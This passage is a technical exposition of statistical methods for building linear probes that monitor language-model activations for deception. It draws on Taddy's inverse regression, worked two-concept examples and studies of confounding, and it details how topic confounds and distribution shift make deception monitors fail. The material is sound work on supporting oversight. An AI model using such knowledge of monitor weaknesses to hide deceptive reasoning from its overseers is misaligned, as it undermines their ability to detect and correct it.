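With 11,940 labels, an unrestricted regression would fit a great deal of noise. Taddy therefore adds the lasso's penalty, known as an L1 penalty. He also divides the labels into targets, whose loadings he wants to interpret, and controls, whose influence he wants to remove. In simplified form, each word's regression minimises

misfit + nλ · (sum of |target loadings| + (1/τ) · sum of |control loadings|).

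Here n is the number of documents and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Taddy chooses λ separately for each word with a standard criterion that estimates the error on new data. He also weakens the penalty on a loading as the loading grows, so that strong effects shrink less than weak ones. Dividing by τ penalizes control loadings less than target loadings.

To see what τ does, suppose that all the deceptive transcripts in a training set are about trading and all the honest ones are about cooking. The data then determine only the sum of a word's loadings on deception and topic. With τ = 1 and a constant penalty rate, the penalty is the same whether the whole effect is assigned to deception or to topic. With τ = 20, a loading on topic is penalized a twentieth as much, so the fit assigns the entire effect to topic. When the correlation is weaker, the data do more to determine how the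 effect is divided, but the penalty still favours assigning it to the controls.

Taddy found that not penalising the controls (setting τ to infinity) left too little for the targets to explain. His controls included a separate term for every business, and together they could fit the word counts almost perfectly, so the target loadings would depend on only a small subset of the reviews. He reports no objective criterion for choosing τ, and he advises readers to look at the results for a range of values and judge them by what they already know.

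### Separating funny from popular on Yelp

The Yelp data cover 11,535 businesses around Phoenix, Arizona. Eleven of the labels were numerical targets, including the review's star rating and the numbers of "funny", "useful" and "cool" votes from other users. The other 11,929 were controls for the business, its city and its category. Taddy subtracted the business's average rating from each review's star rating and divided the votes by the square root of the review's age.

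The loadings are easy to interpret. With τ = 2, a one-standard-deviation rise in the star rating multiplies the expected count of the happy face :-) by 1.46 and that of the sad face :-( by 0.70. But many of the largest loadings at that setting were on words that had little to do with the target. The table gives the number of words with a non-zero loading on each target and a few of the ten words with the largest positive loadings. Some words lack their endings because Taddy removed common suffixes.

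| Target | τ = 2 | τ = 20 | τ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 8,440: prik, banoffee, exquisite | 3,077: heaven, perfection, gem | 508: gem, awesome, wonderful |
| Funny | 6,508: dimsum, reggae, acne | 1,785: dude, idiot, laugh | 120: dear, dude, hipst |
| Useful | 5,230: fiancee, dimsum, harissa | 884: biz-photo, bookmark, www | 33: www, factor, already |
| Cool | 4,031: boulder, hanker, onsite | 577: userid, poem, inspiration | 11: biz-photo, select, along |

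"Prik" is a Thai word for chilli, and Taddy explains that it had a high loading on stars because Thai food gets high ratings. At τ = 20, words of direct praise had replaced such words. At τ = 200, only 11 words still had a loading on "cool", and most of them are hard to connect with it. Taddy used τ = 20 for the rest of the study because it looked like a good balance. He could judge this because words have meanings, but the coordinates of an activation have no names, so someone fitting a deception monitor would find it much harder to notice an equivalent of "prik".

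The SR scores behaved quite differently from the votes themselves:

| Pair | Correlation of votes | Correlation of SR scores |
|---|---|---|
| Funny and useful | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Funny and cool | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Useful and cool | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Taddy interprets the scores as showing how the content is related after controlling for some common cause, such as the number of people who see a page, that increases votes of every kind. Some of the −0.7 could instead be estimation error. When two labels are positively correlated, a regression that overestimates the effect of one tends to underestimate the effect of the other, which pushes their scores apart. This error can't explain all of the −0.7, because it should also have affected "useful" and "cool", whose scores are almost uncorrelated.

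He also looked at individual reviews of 50 to 100 words. The one that users had voted both funniest and most useful was an earnest description of some ancient ruins. The highest "funny" score went to a mock break-up letter to a pizza restaurant, and the highest "useful" score to a grocery review with five photographs. The examples are persuasive, but Taddy had no independent ratings of humour or usefulness to test the scores against. The ranking also depends on whether the scores are adjusted for length. When Taddy divided them by word count, the funniest review was "Holy Mother of God" and the most useful was "Ask for Nick!"

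### Prediction with one number instead of 13,938

If the model is adequate and the covariates are known, the SR score for "funny" should predict funny votes as well as the full text does. Taddy tested this with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data in turn serves as the test set. Two lasso regressions both used all the labels other than votes. One added all 13,938 word counts, and the other added only the SR score and the length of the review. The table shows R², the share of the variation in votes that each regression predicted in new reviews.

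| Votes | Full text | SR score and length |
|---|---|---|
| Funny | 0.308 | 0.316 |
| Useful | 0.291 | 0.296 |
| Cool | 0.339 | 0.341 |

The differences are too small to matter much, but replacing thousands of counts with two numbers did not worsen the results. The text was relevant, since each full-text regression gave non-zero coefficients to at least 4,000 words.

This success doesn't show that controlling for covariates improves prediction. Taddy points out that, to predict a single label, you can fit the inverse regression to that label alone. The resulting score reflects marginal association and can work just as well for simple predictions. His test reviews also came from the same collection as his training reviews, so the test didn't include a shift in how the labels correlate, which is where scores with and without controls should differ most.

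The partial scores were more useful for estimating whether experience causes users to give higher ratings. A regression of stars on the logarithm of a user's review count gave an effect of 0.003 stars per unit, and controlling for the other labels raised it to 0.015. Taddy then also controlled for the text of the review, letting the effect of the wording vary by type of business. Raw word counts would have required nearly 4.7 million coefficients, far more than the number of reviews. He instead used the SR scores for rating and experience, which kept the number of control coefficients to about 13,000, and the estimate rose to 0.020.

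Even by the largest estimate, a user with ten times as many reviews would give only about 0.05 stars more. The estimate measures only how many more stars an experienced user gives than a newcomer who writes the same review. The text may be a mediator, since experience could make people write more favourably.

### Rare words that look informative by chance

Using the number of words as the sample size is less reassuring when the vocabulary is also very large. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) studied speeches in the US Congress from 1873 to 2016. Their data contain 287 million uses of 508,352 two-word phrases, an average of only about eight uses per phrase in each of the 72 sessions of Congress.

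They defined partisanship as the average probability that a listener who starts at 50–50 would assign to a speaker's true party after hearing one phrase. Estimating it from the observed frequencies gives values that are far too high. Suppose the two parties speak equally often and are equally likely to use a certain phrase, which occurs twice in a session. If the two uses are independent, there is a 50% chance that both come from the same party, which would make the phrase look like a perfect sign of party membership. With hundreds of thousands of rare phrases, these coincidences add up to a large overestimate.

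To measure the bias in the plug-in estimate, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned parties to speakers at random, so that true partisanship was exactly one half. The estimate was still far above one half, and it rose and fell over time much as it did with the real parties. The bias depended on how much people spoke in each session and remained substantial even when the team discarded 99% of the phrases.

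Their simplest correction estimates how partisan a phrase is from everyone except the speaker in question, so that a speaker's chance use of a phrase doesn't also affect the estimate of how partisan that phrase is. Their preferred method is DMR with an L1 penalty on the party loadings, which shrinks differences that rest on little evidence. They put almost no penalty on covariates such as state, region and gender, which amounts to a very large τ. When parties were assigned at random, both corrections gave values close to one half.

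The corrections changed the historical conclusion. The uncorrected estimates implied that speech was no more partisan in recent years than in the past. Under the preferred method, the expected probability assigned to a speaker's true party after hearing a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–75 and 57% in 1989–90, but had reached 73% by 2007–09.

SR scores carry the same risk. A rare word that by chance occurs only in the deceptive training transcripts can get a large loading and raise those transcripts' scores. The separation between deceptive and honest transcripts will then look better than it is unless we measure it on transcripts left out of the fit, as Taddy did in his Yelp prediction test. Shuffling the labels and refitting, as Gentzkow and colleagues did, shows how much separation chance alone can produce.

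### Counts that are mostly zero

Most words are absent from most documents, just as most features of a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features) are zero for any one token. The Poisson distribution describes such data badly. If a phrase occurs once per document on average, a Poisson model predicts that 37% of documents will lack it. But if one document in ten contains the phrase ten times and the rest don't contain it, the average is the same and 90% of documents lack it.

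*Text Selection* (Kelly, Manela and Moreira, 2019) replaces each word's Poisson regression with a hurdle model. A logistic regression models whether the word appears, and a Poisson regression models how many more times it appears if it does. Each regression has its own loadings, so a label gets one SR score for inclusion and another for repetition. Together the two scores are sufficient under the model, given the other labels, the document's length and the number of distinct words in it. The two regressions can be fitted separately, so the work can still be split across machines.

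They tested the model on the front page of the *Wall Street Journal*, using its 10,000 most frequent two-word phrases to estimate how well capitalised major financial dealers were in a given month. Financial variables alone gave a typical error of 1.3 percentage points in cross-validation, and adding text with either DMR or the hurdle model reduced this to about 0.7. The two methods performed similarly with a vocabulary of a few hundred phrases. Adding rarer phrases gave the hurdle model an advantage, which shrank again once the vocabulary became very large.

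The distinction can help with phrases such as "financial crisis". In the hurdle model, a single mention on the front page was enough to predict a lower capital ratio, and further mentions had much less effect. Under DMR, every mention adds the same amount to the score.

In a later version of the paper, Kelly and colleagues reanalyzed the congressional speeches and found that earlier spikes in partisanship came from differences in which phrases the parties repeated, while the rise since the 1990s came from differences in which phrases they used at all. A single SR score for party would have combined these two effects.

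## Linear probes and sufficient reductions compared in a two-concept example

Estimation error makes it hard to see how probes and SR projections differ in principle. This example has only two coordinates and known loadings, so we can calculate every score exactly.

Let the target be deception and the covariate a trading topic. The labels v₁ (deception) and v₂ (trading) are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. The activation is

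c = v₁ · (1, 0) + v₂ · (0.6, 0.8) + noise,

where the noise in each coordinate is an independent standard normal variable. Deception raises the first coordinate by 1 and does not change the second. The trading topic raises the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. Call these two loading vectors b₁ and b₂. Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. In the training data, half of the transcripts are deceptive, and trading is the topic of 90% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the honest ones.

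### Four ways to score the same activation

Fisher's linear discriminant takes the difference between the two class means and multiplies it by the inverse of the covariance within each class. Suppose a team trains such a probe on the deception labels alone. The average deceptive activation is b₁ + 0.9b₂ and the average honest one is 0.1b₂, so the difference is b₁ + 0.8b₂, or (1.48, 0.64). The topic also varies within each class, with variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and this adds to the noise. The within-class covariance is therefore I + 0.09b₂b₂′, where I is the identity matrix. Because b₂ has length 1, the inverse is I − (0.09/1.09)b₂b₂′, and the weights are

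w = b₁ + 0.8b₂ − (0.09/1.09) · 1.4 · b₂ = b₁ + 0.684b₂ = (1.41, 0.55).

The 1.4 is the dot product of b₂ with the difference in means. If deception goes from absent to present and the topic stays the same, the expected score rises by w · b₁ = 1.41. If only the topic changes, from cooking to trading, the expected score rises by w · b₂ = 1.28, nearly as much as for deception.

It helps to balance the data so that trading is the topic of half the transcripts in each class. The difference in means is then b₁. The topic has variance 0.25 within each class, so the inverse covariance is I − 0.2b₂b₂′ and the weights are b₁ − 0.12b₂, or (0.93, −0.10). Deception changes the resulting score by 0.93, and topic changes it by 0.48.

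The SR score's weights are Σ⁻¹b₁. The noise covariance Σ is the identity here, so the weights are b₁ regardless of the mix of topics in training. Deception moves the SR score by 1.00, and topic moves it by 0.60.

A covariate-invariant score is a weighted sum whose expected value stays the same when a covariate changes and the target does not. Its weights must have a dot product of zero with b₂. Subtracting from b₁ the part along b₂ gives b₁ − 0.6b₂ = (0.64, −0.48). Deception changes this score by 0.64, and topic does not change it.

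Doubling all the weights would double every shift without improving a monitor, so we have to compare the shifts with the noise in each score. In this example, the standard deviation of that noise equals the length of the weight vector.

| Score | Shift from deception | Shift from topic | Noise | Deception shift in noise units | Topic shift in noise units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant, training mix | 1.41 | 1.28 | 1.51 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
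| Linear discriminant, balanced data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| SR score | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Covariate-invariant score | 0.64 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

### Partial loadings do not make a score invariant

As in the word-count example, the SR score changes with the topic even though its loadings are exactly right. Taddy writes that in SR scores the influence of other attributes "has been removed or minimized", but here that is true only of the weights. The loading vector b₁ is unaffected by the topic, but trading still raises the first coordinate, which is the one the score uses.

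Suppose an operator sets each score's threshold so that 1% of honest cooking transcripts raise an alert. The false-positive rate on honest trading transcripts is then 7.0% for the linear discriminant trained on the original mix, 3.5% for the one trained on balanced data, 4.2% for the SR score and 1% for the covariate-invariant score.

If the operator knows the topic, the SR score is easy to correct. The normalising term in the log-odds formula is 0.5 for cooking and 1.1 for trading, so

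log-odds of deception = z₁ − 0.5 − 0.6v₂ + prior log-odds given the topic.

The 0.6 is exactly the topic's shift. Once the operator subtracts it, honest transcripts have the same distribution of scores for both topics, and deception still moves the score by one noise unit.

The covariate-invariant score doesn't need a topic label, but it separates deceptive from honest transcripts by only 0.8 noise units. Rescaled so that deception moves it by 1, the score is the first coordinate minus 0.75 times the second. The subtraction removes the topic's effect but adds the second coordinate's noise, which raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.25.

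Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the mix of transcripts in deployment. The table gives each score's AUROC on the training mix, a balanced mix and a reversed mix. In the reversed mix, trading is the topic of 10% of deceptive transcripts and 90% of honest ones.

| Score | Training mix | Balanced mix | Reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant, training mix | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
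| Linear discriminant, balanced data | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| SR score, topic unknown | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| SR score minus the topic's shift | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Covariate-invariant score | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The covariate-invariant score has the lowest AUROC of the five on the training mix and on the balanced mix. Among the scores that don't use a topic label, it is the best only on the reversed mix. Removing every trace of a covariate lowers AUROC if the correlation doesn't shift or shifts only mildly.

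An operator who knows the topic can also add the prior log-odds, which are 2.20 for trading and −2.20 for cooking on the training mix. That raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95, mostly because the topic alone gives an AUROC of 0.90. If the mix reverses and the operator keeps the old prior, the AUROC falls to 0.15.

### The general formula

With more labels and correlated noise, let B be the matrix whose columns are the loading vectors. The vector of SR scores is z = B′Σ⁻¹c, where statisticians call Σ⁻¹ the precision matrix. Substituting the mean of c gives

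expected z = constant + (B′Σ⁻¹B)v.

The entry in row k and column l of B′Σ⁻¹B is how far score k moves when label l goes from 0 to 1. In the example, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 elsewhere. To make each score respond only to its own label, multiply by the inverse of this matrix:

u = (B′Σ⁻¹B)⁻¹z.

The expected value of u is a constant plus v, so each entry changes on average by 1 with its own label and does not change with the others. For deception, the formula gives u₁ = (z₁ − 0.6z₂)/0.64, a rescaled version of the earlier covariate-invariant score. Cook treats two reductions as equivalent if an invertible matrix turns one into the other, so the whole vector u contains the same information as z. A monitor loses information only if it keeps u₁ and discards the rest.

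The separation that remains depends on how much the loadings overlap. For two labels, the formula multiplies the SR score's separation by √(1 − r²), where

r = b₁′Σ⁻¹b₂ / √(b₁′Σ⁻¹b₁ · b₂′Σ⁻¹b₂).

Here r is the cosine of the angle between the two loading vectors, measured with the precision matrix. At r = 0.6 the factor is 0.8. At r = 0.9 it is 0.44, and the AUROC in the example would be 0.62. At r = 1, deception and topic both shift the activation in the same direction, so the matrix has no inverse and no weighted sum can respond to one without the other. Adding more covariates to B can reduce the separation further but cannot increase it.

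The formula requires an estimate of Σ. Cook shows that the covariance of the residuals, which are what remains of the data after subtracting the fitted effects of the labels, is a consistent estimate. Using the covariance of the whole dataset instead changes the SR score but not the covariate-invariant scores, because this covariance differs from Σ only along the loadings in B, and the final multiplication cancels that difference.

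### Summing over topics when the topic is unknown

Without a topic label, the best a monitor can do is calculate the probability of deception from both SR scores. Write P(1, 0) for the share of transcripts that are deceptive and not about trading, and so on for the other combinations. Adding up the cases gives

odds of deception = [P(1, 0)e^(z₁ − 0.5) + P(1, 1)e^(z₁ + z₂ − 1.6)] / [P(0, 0) + P(0, 1)e^(z₂ − 0.5)].

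The numerator covers the two ways a transcript can be deceptive, and the denominator covers the two ways it can be honest. The normalising constants 0.5, 1.6 and 0.5 are each half the squared length of the mean activation for one combination of the two concepts. The formula depends on the activation only through z₁ and z₂, as the sufficiency of the full vector z implies, and it would have the same form if the activation had 4,096 coordinates.

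Consider the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both have an SR score of 1 for deception, but nearly everything else about them differs.

| Quantity | Activation (1, 1) | Activation (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| SR score for deception | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SR score for topic | 1.40 | −0.20 |
| Covariate-invariant score u₁ | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Probability of deception, training mix | 65% | 37% |
| Probability of deception, balanced mix | 53% | 58% |
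| Probability of deception, reversed mix | 42% | 74% |

A high second coordinate suggests that a transcript is about trading. This is evidence of deception on the training mix, where most trading transcripts are deceptive. It is weak evidence against deception on the balanced mix, because the topic may explain the high first coordinate. So a monitor that uses the wrong mix can rank two transcripts in the wrong order, even if its vector of scores is sufficient.

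The sums grow quickly as covariates are added. With ten yes-or-no covariates, the numerator and the denominator each have 1,024 terms, and the monitor needs a frequency for each term.

### What common probes assume about the noise

Several common probes are exact under some model of the noise, at least when there is a single label and no covariate.

| Probe | Weights | Model for which it is exact |
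|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Difference between class means | Gaussian noise, uncorrelated, with equal variances |
| Diagonal linear discriminant | Each difference divided by that coordinate's variance | Gaussian noise, uncorrelated |
| Linear discriminant | Inverse within-class covariance times the difference in means | Gaussian noise with the same covariance in both classes |
| Logistic regression | Fitted directly to the labels | Any model whose log-odds are linear in the activation |

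The difference of means corresponds to Cook's simplest normal model, in which the sufficient reduction (SR) uses the loadings as weights. In the two-concept example, a difference-of-means probe trained on balanced data has exactly the same weights as the SR. If it is trained on the original mix instead, its output moves by 1.48 with deception and 1.40 with topic, slightly worse than the linear discriminant.

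The linear discriminant does better because it treats variation in topic as noise and partly cancels it. How much it cancels depends on how strongly the topic affects the activations. If the topic's loading were ten times as large, (6, 8), the SR score would move by 6 with topic. The score from a linear discriminant trained on balanced data would move by only 0.23, so it would be close to invariant even though the training used no topic labels. On the original training mix, however, the discriminant's score would move by 8.6 with topic and 1.2 with deception. The covariance correction can remove a covariate that is balanced across the classes, but a covariate that predicts the label tends to stay in the probe because it helps separate the classes.

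Ignoring correlations between coordinates can also raise a classifier's error. In *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, Lee and Wang simulated data with 100 coordinates and 100 training examples, where the best possible classifier has an error rate of 15.9%. The diagonal linear discriminant's error was 8.5 percentage points above that minimum when the coordinates were uncorrelated, and 24.5 points above it when every pair had a correlation of 0.5. The ordinary linear discriminant can't be computed here, because 100 examples are too few to give an invertible covariance matrix in 100 dimensions. A blend of the full and diagonal covariance matrices kept the gap to 8.5 points without correlation and 9.6 with it, though Lee and Wang chose the blend that gave the best predictions.

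### Probe weights are not loadings

The largest weights in a deception probe don't reliably show which coordinates change when a model deceives. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers in their field often interpreted classifiers trained on brain recordings by looking at the largest weights, and Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on those weights could cut in the wrong place.

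In their first example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The weights are equal in magnitude, although the second channel contains none of the brain signal. The classifier's score is covariate-invariant, with heartbeat as the covariate.

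Correlated noise can have the same effect even without a named covariate. In the second example, two classes have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between them. The noise in the two channels is strongly negatively correlated, and the linear discriminant gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Using both channels raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

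Haufe and colleagues call the quantity people usually want an activation pattern. It says how strongly a factor appears in each channel, which makes it the counterpart of a loading. For a single score, they recover the pattern, up to scale, by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. For several scores, with weights in the columns of W, the patterns are the columns of

A = Σ_x W Σ_s⁻¹,

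where Σ_x is the covariance of the data and Σ_s that of the scores. Applied to the second example, the formula gives a pattern proportional to (1, 0), as it should.

They tested it on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a distractor contributed 60% of the data and the signal 10%. The weights of an unpenalised classifier correlated at 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. Penalties on the weights raised this to at most 0.76, while the recovered patterns all reached at least 0.96. The weights also varied much more between datasets than the patterns did. A sparsity penalty makes the weights easier to inspect, but sparse weights can still read a factor that is present in many channels.

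The formula corrects for noise but not for confounding. In the two-concept example, the pattern of the linear discriminant trained on the original mix is proportional to the raw difference in class means, (1.48, 0.64), so it includes 0.8 of the topic's loading. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns can't separate correlated processes. An inverse regression on both labels can separate deception from the topic if the topic is labelled and only partly correlated with deception. Applying the formula to the two covariate-invariant scores together also returns b₁ and b₂ exactly, but computing those scores already requires the loadings.

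### What logistic regression gives up and what it gains

Logistic regression is a popular choice for probes because it doesn't assume a particular distribution for the activations. It assumes only that the log-odds of the label are a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. In the two-concept example, that holds if the inputs include both the activation and the topic label, and with enough data the weights on the activation then approach the SR weights. If the activation is the only input, the log-odds are the logarithm of the sum over topics, which isn't linear in the activation, so logistic regression can only approximate them.

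Efron's 1975 comparison of logistic regression with the linear discriminant, made for data that fit the Gaussian model, measures how far each method's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. In large samples, this excess shrinks in proportion to the number of examples, so the ratio of the two excesses shows how many more examples logistic regression needs. Lee and Wang reprint his figures for two classes of equal size:

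| Separation in noise units | AUROC of the best score | Relative efficiency of logistic regression | Examples needed per example for the linear discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.995 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.899 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.641 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.343 | 2.92 |

At the separation in the two-concept example, the choice between logistic regression and the linear discriminant hardly matters. Logistic regression becomes much less efficient only when the classes are far apart, because it relies mostly on examples near the boundary, and few examples are then there. The linear discriminant uses every example to estimate the means and the covariance. Unequal class sizes can widen the difference in efficiency. At a separation of 3 with many coordinates, putting 90% of the examples in one class lowers the relative efficiency of logistic regression from 0.641 to 0.511.

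In return, logistic regression is more robust to non-Gaussian data and to errors in the data. Suppose the data are independent Poisson counts and deception raises a rare word's rate from 0.1 to 1 per transcript. As the data grow, logistic regression approaches the correct weight, which is log 10, or 2.30. With classes of equal size, the linear discriminant instead approaches 1.64, because it divides the difference in means by the average variance. Michalek and Tripathi (1980) found that wrong labels and measurement errors typically harm both methods, but that logistic regression does better relative to the linear discriminant than it does with clean data.

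This robustness has limits when the classes have unequal covariances, which Lee and Wang tested by multiplying one class's covariance matrix by up to four. The linear support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin, lost the least accuracy. The linear discriminant lost less than logistic regression, even though the data no longer matched its Gaussian model.

Efron's figures are also for cases with far more examples than coordinates. Lee and Wang ran a simulation with 100 examples and 100 uncorrelated coordinates, only one of which differed between the classes. Penalised logistic regression had an error 15.7 points above the minimum, compared with 9.7 for the support vector machine and 8.5 for the diagonal linear discriminant. A team with 200 labelled transcripts and 4,096 coordinates is even further from Efron's conditions.

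## Ways to make a linear probe control for other concepts

In the two-concept example, we could control for topic only because we knew either the topic label or the true loadings. Several methods add this control to an ordinary linear probe, but they are not all designed to produce the same score.

Some methods are designed to produce a score that is uncorrelated with the covariate. Such a score isn't covariate-invariant if the target and the covariate are correlated. In the example's training mix, 90% of trading transcripts and 10% of cooking transcripts are deceptive, so a score that responds only to deception is higher on average for trading transcripts. For the two averages to be equal, honest trading transcripts have to score lower than honest cooking ones.

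### Changing the training data

The most direct method is to remove the correlation between target and covariate from the training data. In a crossed design, a team collects equal numbers of every combination of the two, such as honest and deceptive transcripts about both trading and cooking. In a matched-pair design, the two texts in each pair differ in the target and as little else as possible. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as an evaluation and the other as real use. Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on toxic sentences and their detoxified rewrites (*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, 2026).

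Averaging the differences within pairs cancels anything the two texts share. In the two-concept example, the average is exactly the deception loading b₁. But anything the rewriting always changes remains, so if detoxified sentences tend to be shorter or blander, the probe can detect length or blandness.

Reweighting uses existing data instead. Suppose a team has 200 transcripts in the proportions of the training mix: 90 deceptive and 10 honest ones about trading, and 10 deceptive and 90 honest ones about cooking. Keeping ten from each group would leave only 40. Reweighting keeps all 200 and gives each transcript in the two rare groups a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 0.56. The estimates are then about as precise as estimates from 72 equally weighted transcripts, because they depend heavily on the 20 rare ones. If a combination is missing altogether, reweighting can't replace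 it.

Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples doesn't remove correlations between the target concept and other concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of an image network, with 50 positive and 50 negative images each. For each object, they then collected images that the probe flagged but that didn't contain the object, and trained a second probe with those images as the positives. The second probes were trained without any images of the target object, yet they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the original probes. Some of the wrongly flagged images may have looked a lot like the target, so background clues may not account for all of the 74%. Even so, a probe's accuracy on such data is weak evidence of which feature it detects.

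A probe trained on decorrelated data learns the marginal association between the activations and the target in an artificial population where target and covariate are unrelated. Its score can still change with the covariate, as the balanced discriminant's did in the two-concept example. Balancing also becomes impractical with many covariates, because each yes-or-no covariate doubles the number of combinations. Continuous covariates are hard to balance without sorting them into bins, as Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) note in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*.

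### Giving the probe the covariates

A team can also leave the data as they are and give the probe the covariates as extra inputs. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this idea to measure what a representation φ adds to a baseline B. They train one probe on both and another on the baseline alone, with zeros in place of the representation, and subtract:

conditional performance = Perf(B, φ) − Perf(B, 0).

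The older practice was to compute Perf(φ) − Perf(B), which lowers a representation's score for lacking information that the baseline already has. Suppose B identifies a word and φ contains only what the context says about its part of speech. Most words can be classified from their identity alone, so φ would do worse than B. But φ distinguishes "run" the noun from "run" the verb, and conditional performance includes that contribution.

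Hewitt and colleagues measured how many bits of information about a label a linear probe can extract. In ELMo, an early language model with two layers above its word vectors, the older method gave 0.20 bits about part of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing, with the word vectors as the baseline, gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halves the apparent decline. In the 12-layer model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that wasn't available from the word vectors also persisted into much deeper layers than the older method had indicated. Conditioning didn't change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

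For a deception monitor, the baseline would be the topic label. On the training mix of the two-concept example, the topic label alone provides 0.53 bits about deception, and a linear probe gets about a third of a bit from the activation alone. The older method would therefore give the activation a score of about −0.2. The activation's conditional performance is about +0.06 bits, because it adds a little information to the topic label.

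Conditional probing was designed as a measurement, but its first probe can also work as a monitor that estimates the partial association. If the log-odds are linear in the activation and the topic label, the probe's activation weights approach the SR weights. Its weight on the topic label includes the prior log-odds, so that weight becomes outdated after a correlation shift. An operator without topic labels can drop the topic term and keep the activation weights, but the resulting score is an SR score, with the usual sensitivity to topic.

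The method becomes unreliable when the activation almost determines the covariate. The probe can then get the same information from the topic label or from the activation, and the data hardly constrain how it divides the weight between them. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that the mean squared error in the activation's estimated effect can be up to 1/(1 − ρ²) times the model's overall excess prediction error, where ρ is the highest correlation between any function of the activation and any function of the covariates. That factor is 5.3 at ρ = 0.9 and 50 at ρ = 0.99. A model can therefore predict deception well and still give a poor estimate of what the activation contributes.

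### Subtracting what the covariates predict

Residualising means predicting the activation from the covariates and training the probe on what is left over. This can easily subtract too much. In the two-concept example, the average trading activation differs from the average cooking activation by b₂ + 0.8b₁. The b₂ term is the effect of topic itself, and the 0.8b₁ term arises because trading transcripts are more often deceptive. Regressing the activation on topic alone subtracts both terms.

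A linear discriminant trained on these residuals has the right direction, b₁, but it scores every trading transcript 0.8 too low, because the subtraction removed 1.4 from the score and topic had raised it by only 0.6. Its AUROC on the training mix is 0.60. Regressing the activation on both labels and subtracting only the part due to topic gives the corrected SR score, which has an AUROC of 0.76. Both versions need the topic label for every transcript at run time.

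Some teams residualise the probe's predictions instead of its inputs. Pfeuffer and colleagues examined this practice, along with other methods that force a prediction to be uncorrelated with a covariate. They assume that the activation X and the covariate Z contribute separately to the expected value of the target Y:

expected Y = constant + f(X) + g(Z).

A model trained on X alone learns f(X) plus whatever part of g(Z) it can predict from X. Statisticians call the extra part omitted variable bias. For example, a network trained to detect alcohol misuse from brain scans can also infer a person's sex from the scan. If misuse is more common among men for social reasons, the network will give any male-looking brain a higher score, even one with no trace of the disorder.

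Controlling for Z means including it in the model so that the fit can recover f(X). If f(X) varies with Z, making a prediction uncorrelated with Z removes that variation too. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that any such prediction is at least as close, in mean squared error, to the activation's residual effect (f(X) minus everything that Z can predict about it) as it is to f(X).

For example, suppose Z measures how formal a text is, and X = Z + e, where Z and e are independent standard normal variables. Suppose also that Y is a suspicion rating equal to X + 2Z plus noise.

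| Method | Resulting prediction |
|---|---|
| Regress Y on X alone | 2X |
| Regress Y on X and Z, keep the part for X | X |
| Residual effect | X − Z |
| Regress Y on X alone, then subtract what Z predicts | 2(X − Z) |
| Use X alone and force the result to be uncorrelated with every function of Z | 0 |

The fourth method produces a prediction that is uncorrelated with Z but still twice as large as the residual effect, so some omitted variable bias remains. This bias can change the direction of the weights when there are many inputs, though with one input it changes only the scale. The last row shows the goal of adversarial training, which penalises a model if a second model can recover the covariate from its predictions. Meeting that goal here leaves nothing of the prediction, because we can't tell from X alone which part of it came from Z. Pfeuffer and colleagues show that both methods recover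 the residual effect when the input fully determines the covariate, as with a surgeon's ink mark in a photograph of skin.

Their own method refits the network's last layer with the covariates as additional inputs, using data that weren't used to train the earlier layers. On brain scans to which they had added confounding, it predicted nearly as well as a model trained on unconfounded data. Like the SR projection, the method relies on the effects being additive.

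### Removing the covariate before training

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) was an early way to control for a covariate without needing its labels at run time. It trains a linear probe for the covariate, removes the probe's direction from every activation, and repeats until no linear probe can predict the covariate. Researchers then train a probe for the target on the remaining activations.

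However, the covariate probe may be reading the target. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when some coordinates contain only the covariate and separate its two values perfectly, while other coordinates contain only the target. A classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples will also use the target's coordinates if they help to separate those examples, although this doesn't improve its accuracy.

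The first projection then mixes the two kinds of coordinate, and later projections can't undo this. Each further step generally shrinks the activations, so enough steps can erase everything. In experiments on natural language inference, sentiment and other tasks, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removed more of the target as the correlation between target and covariate rose, until the target's classifier did no better than chance. When Kumar and colleagues started from a classifier that didn't use the covariate, INLP either made it use the covariate or lowered its accuracy.

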